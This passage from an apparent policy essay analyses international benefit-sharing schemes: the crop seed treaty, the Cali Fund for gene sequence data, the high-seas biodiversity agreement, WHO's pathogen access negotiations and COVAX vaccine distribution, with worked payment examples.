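Xu gives the example of Inmazeb, an Ebola treatment that the American company Regeneron developed using a virus sequence a German institute had uploaded to a public database. The virus came from Guinea, but the benefit-sharing rules covered only physical samples, so Regeneron had no legal duty to share anything with Guinea. Even a strict disclosure rule may not work well for sequence data, because many database entries do not record where the sample came from.

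At an event reported by WHO (2026), the law professor Margo Bagley said that AI could speed up the search for drugs based on traditional medicine but make it harder to trace what knowledge holders had contributed.

The treaty's members must review its scope four years after it enters into force. This review must consider whether to cover derivatives and how to deal with new technologies. Even if the treaty took effect in 2027, the review would not begin until 2031. Patent applications filed in a country before it is bound by the treaty would also stay exempt from the treaty's rules.

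## Replacing contracts with a common fund for seeds, gene sequences and marine life

Contracts and disclosure rules depend on tracing a product to the source of its raw material. This is often impossible for crops and gene sequences, because one product can draw on dozens of sources. Governments have therefore set up common funds, which collect money under standard terms and spend it without working out whose samples led to the payments. The oldest covers crop seeds, the Cali Fund covers gene sequences held as data, and the newest covers life in the high seas. None of them has yet raised much from the companies that use the material.

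### Why country-by-country deals did not suit breeding

Wheat breeders in Mexico developed a group of varieties called Veery, which farmers planted across much of the developing world. Its pedigree included 3,170 crosses among 51 parents from 26 countries. Under a separate contract with each country, the breeders would have needed consent from 26 governments, any of which could have held out for more money. They would also have had to divide the royalty without knowing how much each parent had added to the harvest. The next breeder to use Veery would have faced the same problems with a longer list of parents.

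Gene sequences are even harder to cover by contract. A researcher looking for a heat-resistant enzyme may compare one candidate with millions of sequences in a public database, and even the sequences that don't match help narrow the search. The final product might not contain any of them.

A pooled fund with standard terms removes the need to negotiate and divide each royalty. But a provider gives up the power to set its own price and any special claim on a highly successful product. This is probably a small loss for most countries, given how little they have earned from their Nagoya contracts.

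### The crop seed treaty

FAO's members adopted the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture in 2001, and it took effect in 2004. Like the 1983 Undertaking, it makes seeds widely available, but attaches conditions. Members contribute samples that their governments control to a shared pool covering 64 food and forage crops. The pool includes wheat, rice, maize and potatoes, but not soybeans or tomatoes.

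A breeder who wants a sample signs the Standard Material Transfer Agreement, a contract that members approved in 2006 and that nobody may renegotiate. The breeder may use the sample only for research, breeding and training related to food and agriculture. They may not claim intellectual property rights that restrict access to the sample in the form received, and must pass the same terms on to the next recipient. If a company breaks the contract, FAO can start proceedings on behalf of the whole system, so a gene bank in a poor country doesn't have to sue.

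The contract has three payment rules:

| Situation | Payment |
|---|---|
| A company sells a variety that contains pooled material and prevents others from using the variety for further breeding | 1.1 percent of sales after deducting 30 percent, or 0.77 percent of sales |
| A company sells such a variety but lets others breed from it | Voluntary |
| A company chooses in advance to pay on everything it sells of that crop | 0.5 percent of sales for ten years, whether or not the products contain pooled material |

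Suppose a company sells $10 million of seed from a new maize variety descended from a pooled sample. If it has a patent that stops competitors from breeding with the variety, it owes the fund $77,000. Under ordinary plant breeders' rights, competitors can usually use the variety as a parent, so the company owes nothing. The rule rewards companies for keeping varieties open to other breeders, which may be worth more to agriculture than the fee, but it also means the fund can receive nothing from a variety that sells well.

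The first sizeable payment from a company came in 2018, twelve years after members approved the contract. Nunhems, a vegetable seed company based in the Netherlands, paid $119,083 for ten varieties. By then the treaty's Benefit-sharing Fund had committed more than $20 million to projects in developing countries, nearly all of it from governments. Norway, for instance, gives the equivalent of 0.1 percent of its domestic seed sales each year.

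Breeding takes a decade or more, which explains part of the delay. But companies can also avoid the contract by breeding from their own collections or from samples they obtained before it existed. Paying 0.5 percent on a whole crop would have made tracing unnecessary, but hardly any companies chose this option because they would have to pay for products on which they would otherwise owe nothing.

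The treaty has done much better at providing access. Gene banks have sent out millions of samples under the standard contract, without negotiating each transfer separately. A scheme's designers could reasonably count this access as its main benefit, although breeders in rich countries receive it as well as those in poor ones.

Members have spent more than a decade trying to raise more money from users. Under the main proposal, companies would subscribe to the whole pool by paying a small percentage of their seed sales each year, and members would add more crops in exchange. Talks failed in Rome in 2019, largely over whether companies should also pay for using sequence data, and resumed in 2022. The treaty's governing body met in Lima in November 2025 and again did not agree on the package, so the 2006 payment terms remain in place.

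### Who should pay into the Cali Fund

The same dispute led the Convention on Biological Diversity to create its own fund for sequence data, which companies can often download without a permit or contract. The convention's members, meeting in Colombia, agreed on the Cali Fund in late 2024 and launched it in February 2025. They did not settle who owns the data. In their decision, they recalled states' sovereign rights over natural resources but also noted a belief that all natural genetic information belongs to Mother Earth.

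The fund is meant to collect from large companies in sectors that rely on sequence data. According to Inf'OGM's *The Cali Fund one year on the promise is fading*, a company counts as large if it meets at least two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in annual turnover, and $5 million in average annual profit over the previous three years. The sectors include drugs, cosmetics, biotechnology, and plant and animal breeding. An agency report in the Lokmat Times also lists makers of sequencing equipment, and information and scientific services related to sequence data, including AI. Universities, public databases and public research institutes are exempt, as are companies in these sectors that don't rely on sequence data.

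Inf'OGM, a French publication critical of genetically modified crops, objects that public laboratories also use the data and license the resulting patents to industry. The fund's terms would still apply to a licensee that was large enough and used sequence data itself. But a company might argue that it had bought a finished invention and never used the data, and members have not defined indirect use.

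The suggested rates are 1 percent of profit or 0.1 percent of revenue, which produce the same payment when profit is 10 percent of revenue. A company with $1 billion in revenue would pay $1 million under the revenue rate, whatever its profit. Under the profit rate, it would pay $3 million on a profit of $300 million and $300,000 on a profit of $30 million. If companies can choose which rate to use, this company would never need to pay more than $1 million.

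Half of the Cali Fund's money is intended for indigenous peoples and local communities, according to Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*. But payment is voluntary, because the founding decision states only that companies "should" contribute.

### What the fund has received

By 20 October 2026 the Cali Fund had received $7,085, according to *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times. Prozomix of Britain had paid $5,000, the Belgian company E-BIOM $1,085, and the British start-up TierraViva AI $1,000. Two other companies had pledged a total of $3,571. A preparatory document had mentioned the possibility of raising $1 billion a year, which would require companies with combined annual revenue of about $1 trillion to pay the 0.1 percent rate.

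TierraViva AI contributed without being asked. In a letter to the convention's secretariat, the company said that it used public sequence data but was too small to meet the turnover and profit thresholds, and promised to give more as it grew (TierraViva AI, 2025). A company just large enough to meet those thresholds would owe about $50,000 at the suggested rates, seven times the total the fund had collected, so it seems no large company had paid in full for even one year.

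The Straits Times reported several reasons for holding back:

- Competitors do not pay. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French policy institute, said that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its rivals don't.
- No country has a law that encourages contributions, and none is considering one, according to Pakhi Das of the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet.
- A company could pay the fund and then face a second charge under a national access law. The fund is meant to issue certificates of payment, but national authorities would have to accept them.
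- Companies want safeguards on how the fund spends their money.

The drug industry's international federation also argues that the fund overlaps with existing law and rests on a misunderstanding of how companies use data to discover medicines. That may justify changing the base used to calculate payments, but it does not explain why even companies that accept the principle have given so little. The lack of any penalty is probably a bigger reason. Landry considers it too early to call the fund a failure, since governments could still create stronger incentives. Less than two years is a short time to pass national laws, although companies could have contributed without them.

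Some governments also have doubts about who controls the fund. In August 2026, Egypt, speaking for the 54 countries of the African Group, and South Africa, speaking for 20 countries with exceptionally rich biodiversity, called for members to review the fund's governing documents. These include an agreement between the convention's secretariat and the UN agencies that run the fund, according to Third World Network.

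### What the Yerevan conference decided

The convention's members met in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026 and approved all the major texts on the agenda, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The conference president's draft decision on sequence data, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, keeps the two suggested rates and leaves payment voluntary. It sends most of the difficult questions to a new working group, which is to report to the next conference, in Ecuador in 2028.

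One of those questions is whether a company should pay only on products and services that use sequence data, instead of on its whole revenue. If a quarter of the $1 billion company's sales came from such products, its payment at the revenue rate would fall from $1 million to $250,000. Companies might find this fairer, but someone would have to decide which products count, which would bring back much of the tracing problem the fund was meant to avoid. The draft also asks governments for their views on what "direct and indirect use" means.

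To attract payments in the meantime, the draft supports annual certificates for companies that contribute money. It includes a question to governments about what they would need to do to recognise the certificates in national law. Until governments recognise them, the certificates will not protect companies from a second charge.

The draft lets the fund's steering committee pay out money before the 2028 conference only if the fund reaches $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had received by October. At exactly that level, the first payout would work as follows:

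1. Half, or $75 million, goes to developing countries and former communist countries moving to market economies. They share $15 million equally and $7.5 million according to income, with poorer countries receiving more. The remaining $52.5 million follows an index of each country's biodiversity.
2. The other $75 million goes to indigenous peoples and local communities. Those in the countries eligible for the first half get $67.5 million, and those in developed countries get $7.5 million.

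Unlike the formula proposed for seabed royalties, this one does not use population directly. Most of the countries' half depends on their biodiversity, which roughly reflects what they might have contributed to the databases, so no one has to trace individual sequences. Depending on national law, the communities' half could go directly to institutions they choose, without passing through a government.

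Public money was much easier to find in Yerevan. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) reports that governments and other funders announced nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity funding. That money may not all be paid, and none of the largest items were charges on companies for using genetic data.

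### Paying in advance for marine life on the high seas

The high-seas biodiversity agreement took effect on 17 January 2026. It covers both the waters and the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and its subjects include marine genetic resources, such as a deep-sea vent microbe that yields a useful enzyme. No country can demand consent for taking the microbe, because no country owns it. Researchers instead notify a central clearing-house before an expedition and receive an identifier that later users of the collected material are supposed to cite.

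In the negotiations, developing countries wanted a share of the profits from such discoveries. Several rich countries replied that there were few profits so far and that a charge could discourage research. The compromise was that developed members start paying before anyone sells a product. Every year, each pays into a special fund an amount equal to 50 percent of its assessed contribution, its compulsory share of the agreement's running costs.

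Suppose the annual budget is $10 million and a developed country's share is 8 percent. The country would pay $800,000 towards the budget and another $400,000 into the special fund. If developed members together cover 60 percent of the budget, the fund receives $3 million a year. This income is predictable, but it depends on the cost of the secretariat, not on the value of marine life. A member that wants to limit its payments has a reason to argue for a small budget.

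The agreement requires the first conference of its members to take place by 17 January 2027. The conference has to adopt a budget before anyone can calculate these contributions.

### Compulsory payment and what triggers it

| | Crop seed treaty | Cali Fund | High-seas agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is meant to pay | Companies that use pooled seed | Large companies in sectors that use sequence data | Developed member states |
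| Is payment compulsory? | Only for varieties closed to other breeders, or if the company opts to pay on a whole crop | No | Yes |
| What triggers it | Sale of a variety | Use of the data, in any year | Membership |
| What weakens it | Users can avoid the trigger | Users can decline to pay | Non-members pay nothing |

The crop seed treaty shows that a legal duty to pay does little if companies can easily stay outside it. The Cali Fund has a much broader base but imposes no legal duty to pay. At its suggested rates, a few dozen large companies could contribute more each year than all the payments governments have reported under the Nagoya Protocol. National laws could make payment compulsory, and South Africa's rooibos levy and India's charges on seed companies suggest that this works when a government regulates the companies and can stop them from trading. For sequence data, a charge on sales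 within a country would be harder to escape than one based on where the research took place, because a company can move a laboratory more easily than it can give up the European market.

Membership payments remove the need to detect who has used a resource, since a treaty secretariat knows who its members are. They also produce money early, which helps if poor countries need training before they can use the resource. But taxpayers bear the cost, while a company that sells an enzyme derived from the resource pays nothing extra. The United States signed the high-seas agreement in 2023 but did not ratify it, so an American company could profit from a marine microbe while its government stays outside the fund. Government funding is also falling short. Carbon Brief reports that developed countries missed their target of $20 billion a year for nature by 2025, and that delegates in Yerevan pointed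 to a 27 percent fall in environmental funding for 2026–2030. An assessed contribution is safer than ordinary aid because it is a treaty obligation, though governments can still pay late.

The high-seas agreement allows its conference of members to replace the advance payments with charges linked to use, such as milestone payments, a percentage of sales, or a periodic fee that rises with a member's overall level of activity. If the conference cannot reach consensus, it can decide by a three-quarters majority. A member that needs time to prepare can postpone the new charges for up to four years, but it must keep making the advance payments until then.

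## Exchanging pathogen samples for vaccines

Money from a common fund is of little use in an epidemic if richer countries have already bought all the vaccine, so governments that share dangerous viruses have asked for vaccine in return. Such an exchange has existed for influenza since 2011, and governments are now trying to extend it to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. They disagree mainly about when a company must promise to share what it makes.

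### Indonesia's refusal in 2007

For decades, national laboratories sent influenza samples to WHO's laboratory network without asking for anything in return. The network studied the viruses, prepared versions suitable for vaccines, and gave them to manufacturers for free. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more people there than in any other country. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. In a pandemic, Indonesians would probably have been among the last to get the vaccine.

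Indonesia had leverage because influenza keeps changing and old samples lose value. Scientists needed recent samples to see whether H5N1 was starting to spread between people, and manufacturers needed them to keep vaccines up to date. Indonesia had nearly half of the new human cases, more than any other country. By contrast, a collector who already has a plant can often do without the country it came from.

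Indonesia's government based its refusal on the sovereignty over genetic resources that the Convention on Biological Diversity had recognised in 1992. Critics replied that withholding a virus endangered everyone, including Indonesians. They were right about the danger, but WHO had little to offer a country that had shared its samples and did not expect to receive vaccine. WHO's health regulations require governments to report serious outbreaks but do not clearly oblige them to share samples.

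In May 2007 WHO's members agreed to negotiate new terms. The talks were still going on when the swine flu pandemic began in 2009. Rich countries had reserved most of the vaccine in advance, and Australia made its manufacturer supply Australians first. WHO eventually sent 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, many of them after the pandemic had peaked.

### The influenza framework of 2011

The Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which WHO's members adopted in May 2011, covers influenza viruses that could cause a human pandemic but not ordinary seasonal strains. It uses two standard contracts:

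- Laboratories inside WHO's network exchange samples on fixed terms and agree that they should not seek patents on them.
- Anyone outside the network who receives samples, such as a vaccine company, signs a contract with WHO. The company signs once, and the contract also covers samples it receives later.

A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs chooses at least two promises from a list. It can donate at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine doses as it makes them, or reserve at least 10 percent for WHO at an affordable price. It can also make similar promises for antivirals, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. WHO may negotiate percentages between 5 and 20.

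If a company makes 10 million doses a week and has promised to donate 10 percent and reserve another 10 percent, WHO could get 2 million doses every week from the start of production. A promise of 20 percent of the year's output would help much less, because the company could fill its other orders first and deliver WHO's share in December.

Companies that use the network must also together contribute about $28 million a year, half of what the network cost to run in 2010. That is more than four times what governments have reported receiving in an average year under the Nagoya Protocol. By the early 2020s companies had paid more than $200 million, most of which WHO spends on preparing developing countries for a pandemic. Companies probably pay because they also need the network every year to recommend strains for seasonal vaccines and supply viruses for making them.

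WHO has estimated that its contracts with vaccine makers would provide more than 400 million doses, enough to give one dose to about 5 percent of the world's population. No influenza pandemic has occurred since 2009, so no company has had to deliver them. The contracts don't bind the governments of the countries where the factories are, and those governments could ban exports as soon as a pandemic began. If a company failed to deliver, WHO could take it to arbitration, but the ruling might come too late for the people who needed the vaccine.

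The framework also has a gap that has grown as technology has advanced. A company must agree to share doses when it receives a physical sample, but not when it makes its vaccine from a downloaded gene sequence.

### The 20 percent target in Article 12

Many countries became less willing to share pathogen samples openly after the highly unequal supply of COVID-19 vaccines, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *Pandemic Agreement's unfinished chapter*. Article 12 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement of 20 May 2025 responds to this by outlining a pathogen access and benefit-sharing system (PABS). PABS covers both samples and sequences, and requires countries to share them "on an equal footing" with the benefits from their use.

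In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer must give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of its real-time production of vaccines, treatments and tests for the pathogen. The manufacturer donates at least 10 percent of its production, and WHO can buy the rest of the 20 percent at affordable prices. WHO would distribute the products according to public health risk and need, paying particular attention to developing countries.

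These amounts could be considerably smaller in practice because they apply only to "participating" manufacturers. If the manufacturers that sign contracts make 60 percent of the world's supply, WHO's target is 12 percent of the world's supply, including at least 6 percent as a donation. If the company with the best vaccine doesn't sign, WHO has no claim on that vaccine.

The agreement fixes these percentages only for a pandemic emergency, the highest level of alert. An epidemic that kills thousands of people in three countries might never reach that level. Several developing countries therefore want supplies of these products guaranteed earlier, when vaccines could still stop a disease from spreading.

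### Why the agreement waits for its annex

Countries cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted an annex setting out how PABS will work. The January 2026 issue of *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* describes this arrangement as unusual in international law. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect, according to *Negotiating Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS)*.

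The delay gives developing countries some leverage, because governments that want stronger rules on preventing and reporting outbreaks can't get them without agreeing on the terms of the exchange. But if a pandemic begins before those terms are settled, the 20 percent target won't be binding.

The negotiators missed their first deadline, and on 22 May 2026 the World Health Assembly extended the talks by one year, according to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The new mandate expressly includes legally binding contracts between manufacturers and WHO. Buder thinks this leaves less room for a system based on voluntary promises, although it does not settle what the contracts will contain.

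### The federated and hybrid models

Two competing designs were on the table at the seventh meeting, in July. Under the Africa Group's federated model, countries keep their sequence data in national or regional databases connected to a WHO hub. A vaccine company would get access as follows, according to Cullinan (2026), in *Pandemic Talks*:

1. The company registers once with a central catalogue and receives a credential.
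2. It signs a contract with WHO promising to donate 10 percent of any resulting products and supply another 10 percent at cost.
3. It accepts a data access agreement with the country or regional body that holds the data.
4. It analyses the data inside a secure online system and takes away the results.

The company could download the raw sequence only with the provider's permission. Physical samples would still travel between laboratories, under a standard contract that the recipient accepts before shipment.

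The EU's hybrid model builds on existing laboratories and databases. It lets each provider choose among three routes, which the slides *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026) compare to traffic lights. On the green route, the user accepts basic terms such as safety rules but makes no promise to share benefits. On the orange route, the user commits to signing a benefit-sharing contract later. On the red route, the user must sign the contract before getting access.

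| | Federated model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Where sequence data stay | National or regional databases linked to a WHO hub | Existing databases that WHO recognises |
| Who may use the data | Registered users | Registered users, or anonymous users who click to accept terms, depending on the database |
| When a manufacturer promises benefits | Before access | Before access, later or not at all, depending on the route |
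| Sharing outside the system | Federated access is the only route | Countries may still make bilateral deals or use other databases |

Both models would give samples permanent identifiers that stay attached to the sequences made from them. The identifiers would help show where a sequence came from and who passed it on. Buder points out that an identifier does not by itself create a legal obligation.

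WHO's secretariat offered a third design, meant to combine the proposals. The design attracted little interest, and delegates from both rich and poor countries complained that it misrepresented them, according to *Working group considers conceptual design of PABS system* by Shashikant and Ramakrishnan (2026), who write for Third World Network.

### The developing countries' case for binding contracts

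In December 2025 more than 80 developing countries submitted draft standard contracts. They want every user to accept the terms before receiving anything. The EU and other industrial countries have preferred an annex with minimum requirements, which would leave WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer.

The main argument for standard contracts is that a country cannot take back a virus after sharing it. A company that can delay signing until it has a vaccine negotiates when it has the most to sell and WHO has the least to offer. The South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), a policy brief from an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, objects to requiring governments to share pathogens while letting companies choose whether to join. To reduce this imbalance, governments' duties could start only after enough manufacturers had signed, much as the 1994 seabed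 agreement required a minimum number of investor states to take effect.

The orange route seems especially weak because the hybrid model sets no deadline for completing the contract and does not specify what happens if a user never signs. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan trace the route to the EU's own Nagoya regulation, which lets users obtain pathogens quickly in an emergency but requires them to complete the contract within a set time.

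Eleven legal experts reached a similar conclusion in a brief submitted by the AIDS Healthcare Foundation's Brazilian branch and Third World Network. *Legal experts reject WHO-proposed pathogen sharing model* (Muhoozi, 2026) reports that they found the hybrid model incompatible with Article 12 because it separates access from benefits and leaves too much to later negotiation. Both organisations campaign on this issue, so the brief is better read as a legal argument than as a neutral ruling. The EU can answer that any provider who wants a contract first may choose the red route.

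That answer works only while one country has the virus. If a new disease appears in a country that chooses the red route and spreads to a neighbour that chooses green, a company can use the neighbour's sequence without promising anything. The first country's choice would then protect it for perhaps a few weeks. Countries that share a useful plant face the same problem under Nagoya.

### Anonymous access to sequence databases

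Scientists already use databases with very different rules. GenBank gives anyone unrestricted access without registration, while GISAID requires users to identify themselves and accept terms. Pathoplexus, a newer database, lets scientists release a sequence openly or restrict its use for a limited time.

Developing countries want PABS to recognise only databases that register users. An anonymous user can click to accept an obligation, but WHO would have to identify that user before enforcing it. The legal brief also raises concerns about biosafety and biosecurity.

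Supporters of the hybrid model say PABS must fit the way scientists share data. Alexandra Finch of the Panel for a Global Public Health Convention, quoted by Cullinan, thinks a hybrid system could attract more benefits, but only with enforceable obligations and identifiers that trace use. Registration may be less of an obstacle than the dispute suggests. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan note that Germany has described GISAID as open access, and that Pathoplexus reportedly told negotiators registration need not conflict with its values.

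Registration would give WHO a list of companies to approach, but it would not solve the problem alone, because a registered user could still make a vaccine from a sequence it found elsewhere.

### The industry's case for speed

Drug companies want immediate access to pathogens, without negotiating first. COVID-19 is a strong example in their favor. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the American company Moderna gave the first volunteer an experimental vaccine about nine weeks later. A delay of a few weeks at the start could have caused many deaths.

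The EU adds that contracts should not impose the same duties on every user from the earliest stage of research. According to Buder, the EU and other industrial countries warn that rigid rules could burden small companies and encourage users to avoid the system. A university team studying how a virus enters cells may never sell anything, so asking it to promise 20 percent of a future product would make little sense.

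The Africa Group replies that a European project for sharing human genomic data already works across 22 countries and answers queries in about 5 to 30 minutes. This shows that data can stay in national databases without long waits. But designing a vaccine is harder than answering a query, and a company may need the complete sequence to do it. A provider that refused to allow a download could still slow the work.

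Signing contracts in advance addresses much of the industry's objection, as influenza companies have shown since 2011. A scheme could also register researchers immediately and require doses only from those who later make a product. A company that nobody expected to be important is a harder case, because it might have to sign during the first days of an outbreak.

### Enforcing the promise when a company sells its product

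Knowledge Ecology International, a US group that campaigns for access to medicines, thinks both sides attach too much importance to controlling samples. Its director argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026) that companies will often have other sources for a pathogen, and that proving which sequence they used may be technically impractical. Conditions on data could also prevent the collaboration that produces vaccines quickly.

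The group proposes that governments require any manufacturer that registers or sells pandemic products to show that it has a binding agreement with WHO on access to those products. Researchers could then share sequences freely, and nobody would need to trace a vaccine to a sample. A company that refused to sign an agreement could lose the right to sell, as with South Africa's rooibos levy.

The proposal has the better enforcement point, but its effectiveness depends on which governments adopt it. A poor country that refused to register a vaccine in a pandemic would mainly harm its own people. A similar threat from the EU would be much more serious for a company, but European governments would have to be willing to delay a vaccine their own voters wanted. Requiring companies to agree before an emergency would probably be safest.

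When the ninth meeting opened on 2 November, Pakistan responded to the claim that companies can find pathogens elsewhere. It said that a sequence's "availability somewhere" did not amount to timely and lawful access under agreed rules (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). A large drug company may well prefer a reliable legal source to a legal dispute over an informal one, but it is less clear how much it would pay for that certainty.

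### American bilateral deals

The United States left WHO in January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. By then it had begun making arrangements that could become a separate channel for samples. In December 2025 it signed bilateral health agreements with 14 African countries, according to news reports cited by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, 2026). MSF also lists a model agreement for sharing specimens.

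Such deals can compete with PABS even if they cover only a few countries. A health ministry that depends on American money for HIV treatment gets that money now, while PABS offers doses in a pandemic that may be years away. If American laboratories pass the samples on to manufacturers, those companies have less reason to sign a contract with WHO. A supplying country could still ask for vaccine in its deal, but it would negotiate alone with a much richer government.

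The deals also strain African unity in the talks. In the negotiations on the main agreement, 47 African countries spoke as a group, according to Global Health Matters' *Behind the scenes of the pandemic agreement*. Members of that group with bilateral obligations may find it hard to support a system in which countries share samples only through WHO.

The hybrid model takes bilateral deals as part of its starting point. The South Centre told the November meeting that countries should share mainly through PABS (South Centre, *Intergovernmental Working Group on the WHO Pandemic Agreement (IGWG)*, 2026). But the annex cannot bind the United States, so any limit on those deals would have to apply to the countries that supply the samples.

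### What negotiators still had to settle in November

At the September meeting, members made some progress on which pathogens to include. Ramakrishnan reported that they now broadly agree to combine a regularly updated list with a risk assessment for new pathogens. They also removed a note about possibly excluding influenza, which already has its own framework.

Governments did not agree on how quickly a country must notify WHO after identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Many, mainly from developed countries, want a 24-hour deadline. The EU fears that a country might otherwise keep quiet because nobody is ill yet. Other governments want to assess the risk first, since a scientist may find a new virus in a remote bat cave where it poses no immediate danger to people.

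Some developed countries also wanted access to pathogens that could cause smaller international emergencies, without promising products during those emergencies. A delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that countries would not accept a duty to share while others refused contracts and early benefits.

At the November meeting, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, urged members to accept a workable system and improve it later. That could be sensible for technical matters such as the list of pathogens. Developing countries have more reason to be careful about the contracts, because once they accept the annex, the rest of the agreement can take effect and they would lose much of their leverage. WHO announced on 13 November that members had recommitted to finishing by May 2027, but they had not yet chosen between the two models.

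## Sharing scarce vaccines during COVID-19

The production share planned for the next pandemic is a response to the last one, when poorer countries tried to buy vaccines jointly with richer ones. The joint scheme, COVAX, is the closest precedent for sharing a new technology that a few firms make in a few countries, as with advanced chips and AI models. COVAX delivered nearly 2 billion doses, but most came after rich countries had vaccinated their own people. Developing countries also asked to suspend patent rules so that they could make vaccines themselves, and got a much narrower concession 20 months later.

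### The design of COVAX

WHO launched COVAX in April 2020 with Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, and CEPI, which funds vaccine development. It eventually had 193 participants, according to Cooper, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study*, an evaluation that Gavi commissioned. Participants joined on one of two sets of terms:

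- Donors paid for the vaccines of 92 low- and middle-income countries.
- Richer countries paid for their own. They could commit to buying whatever COVAX allocated to them, or pay more upfront for the right to choose among vaccines. Gavi's *COVAX self financing participants legal agreements and explanatory note* put the expected final cost at the same level for both options.

COVAX would order from several developers before anyone knew whose vaccine worked, so a country that joined would get some vaccine as long as one developer succeeded. The combined order would also be large enough to secure low prices and encourage companies to build factories early.

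COVAX planned to distribute doses in proportion to population until every participating country could vaccinate 20 percent of its people, starting with health workers and then those most at risk. At two doses per person, a country of 10 million people would need 4 million doses to reach 20 percent, and a country of 100 million would need 40 million. If only 11 million doses were available for the two, the smaller country would get 1 million and the larger one 10 million, regardless of their incomes.

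*COVID-19 Vaccines*, a study of the early vaccination effort, criticises the 20 percent target as too low to control the virus. Earlier research suggested that control would require coverage of at least 40 to 50 percent. The criticism is fair, although 20 percent coverage could still have protected most of the people most likely to die. Knowledge Ecology International objected that the terms gave paying countries choices that donor-funded countries did not have.

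### Why rich countries bought first

COVAX's designers expected rich countries to buy some vaccine separately, but not nearly as much as they did. Countries with 13 percent of the world's population had secured 51 percent of vaccines in advance, according to *From necessity to flexibility*, an article on the patent negotiations. Each step made sense for the government taking it:

1. In mid-2020 nobody knew which vaccines would work. If each had a 50 percent chance, a government that ordered one would have even odds of getting nothing. With five separate orders, it would have a 97 percent chance of getting at least one that worked.
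2. To be safe, the government had to order enough for its whole population from each developer. If half of the five succeeded, it would end up with two and a half times what it needed.
3. Companies gave priority to rich customers, who could sign large contracts early. COVAX first had to raise money from donors, many of whom needed months to approve it.
4. When several vaccines worked, rich governments had more on order than they could use. But the doses arrived gradually, and few governments would give up their place in the queue while their own voters were waiting.

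COVAX offered rich countries insurance that they could also buy on their own. Membership then became a backup for them, but they still had a claim on COVAX's limited supply. More cash in 2020 might have helped, but Cooper and colleagues found it unclear how much the cash shortage delayed COVAX's contracts, or whether earlier contracts would have led to earlier deliveries.

COVAX's allocation rule made the inequality harder to correct. Until September 2021, the rule did not account for vaccines that countries had obtained elsewhere, so a country with plenty could receive the same share as one with none. After that, COVAX gave more weight to countries with low vaccination rates.

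### India's export halt

For the donor-funded countries, COVAX relied mainly on the Serum Institute of India, which made the AstraZeneca vaccine under licence. The first international delivery reached Ghana on 24 February 2021. Within 42 days COVAX had sent 38 million doses to 100 countries, although Gavi's *COVAX reaches over 100 economies 42 days after first international delivery* (2021) already mentioned delays.

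By then a severe wave of infections had begun in India, and its government had halted vaccine exports. The halt lasted most of the year. COVAX's deliveries were small and irregular until July and rose sharply only in the last three months of 2021. Many countries lost patience and looked for other suppliers.

Gavi and the Gates Foundation had paid to expand the Serum Institute's capacity so that it could supply poor countries. During the halt, the Indian government bought the output instead, and Cooper and colleagues found that this raised India's vaccination rate. India was one of the donor-funded countries and was having one of the worst outbreaks of the pandemic, so the doses still went where they were needed. But countries such as Ghana had no say, because COVAX's contract, like WHO's influenza contracts, did not bind the manufacturer's government.

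Richer exporters also restricted shipments. The EU began requiring permits for vaccine exports in January 2021, and in March Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia. A buyer can reduce this risk by ordering from factories in several countries, even if some charge more. COVAX had little chance to do this in early 2021 because richer customers had already reserved most of the other factories' output.

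### How donations replaced purchases

Supply recovered in late 2021, partly because rich countries began to donate doses. Some of these doses were surplus, and the United States bought others from Pfizer for COVAX to distribute. By 2022 COVAX had more vaccine than countries wanted.

Donations were a poor substitute for orders that arrived on time. Donors decided which vaccine to send and when, and some doses arrived close to expiry. A health ministry might then have only weeks to find refrigerators, staff and the right syringes. Gavi approved $775 million for this work in June 2021, but little of it had reached countries by the end of that year.

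COVAX kept accepting donations in 2022 and 2023 while renegotiating its own purchase contracts. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) attributes this partly to likely pressure from rich countries and donors. Donations made up 80 percent of the 77 million doses that COVAX delivered to lower-income countries between January and May 2023. COVAX still had $2.7 billion unspent, according to Usher's *Gavi commits USD 1.65 billion for COVID vaccines* (2023), but demand for the vaccines was by then close to zero.

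### Targets and deliveries

COVAX closed on 31 December 2023. The last column of the table comes from Gavi's *COVAX update* (2023) and the others from Cooper and colleagues.

| | Target for end of 2021 | Delivered by end of 2021 | Delivered by 2 October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 2 billion doses | Almost 1 billion | 1.97 billion |
| Donor-funded countries | 950 million doses | 833 million | 1.76 billion |

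COVAX came close to meeting its 2021 target, but almost two years late. It did better for donor-funded countries, which had received 88 percent of their target by the end of 2021. But annual totals don't show when doses arrived, and those delivered in December 2021 came too late for people who had died earlier that year.

The poorest countries depended on COVAX most. In 2021 it supplied 79 percent of the vaccine that donor-funded low-income countries received, but only 1.3 percent of what the rich member countries received. Most of the rich members did not need the scheme, though they had paid into it.

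### How many lives faster sharing might have saved

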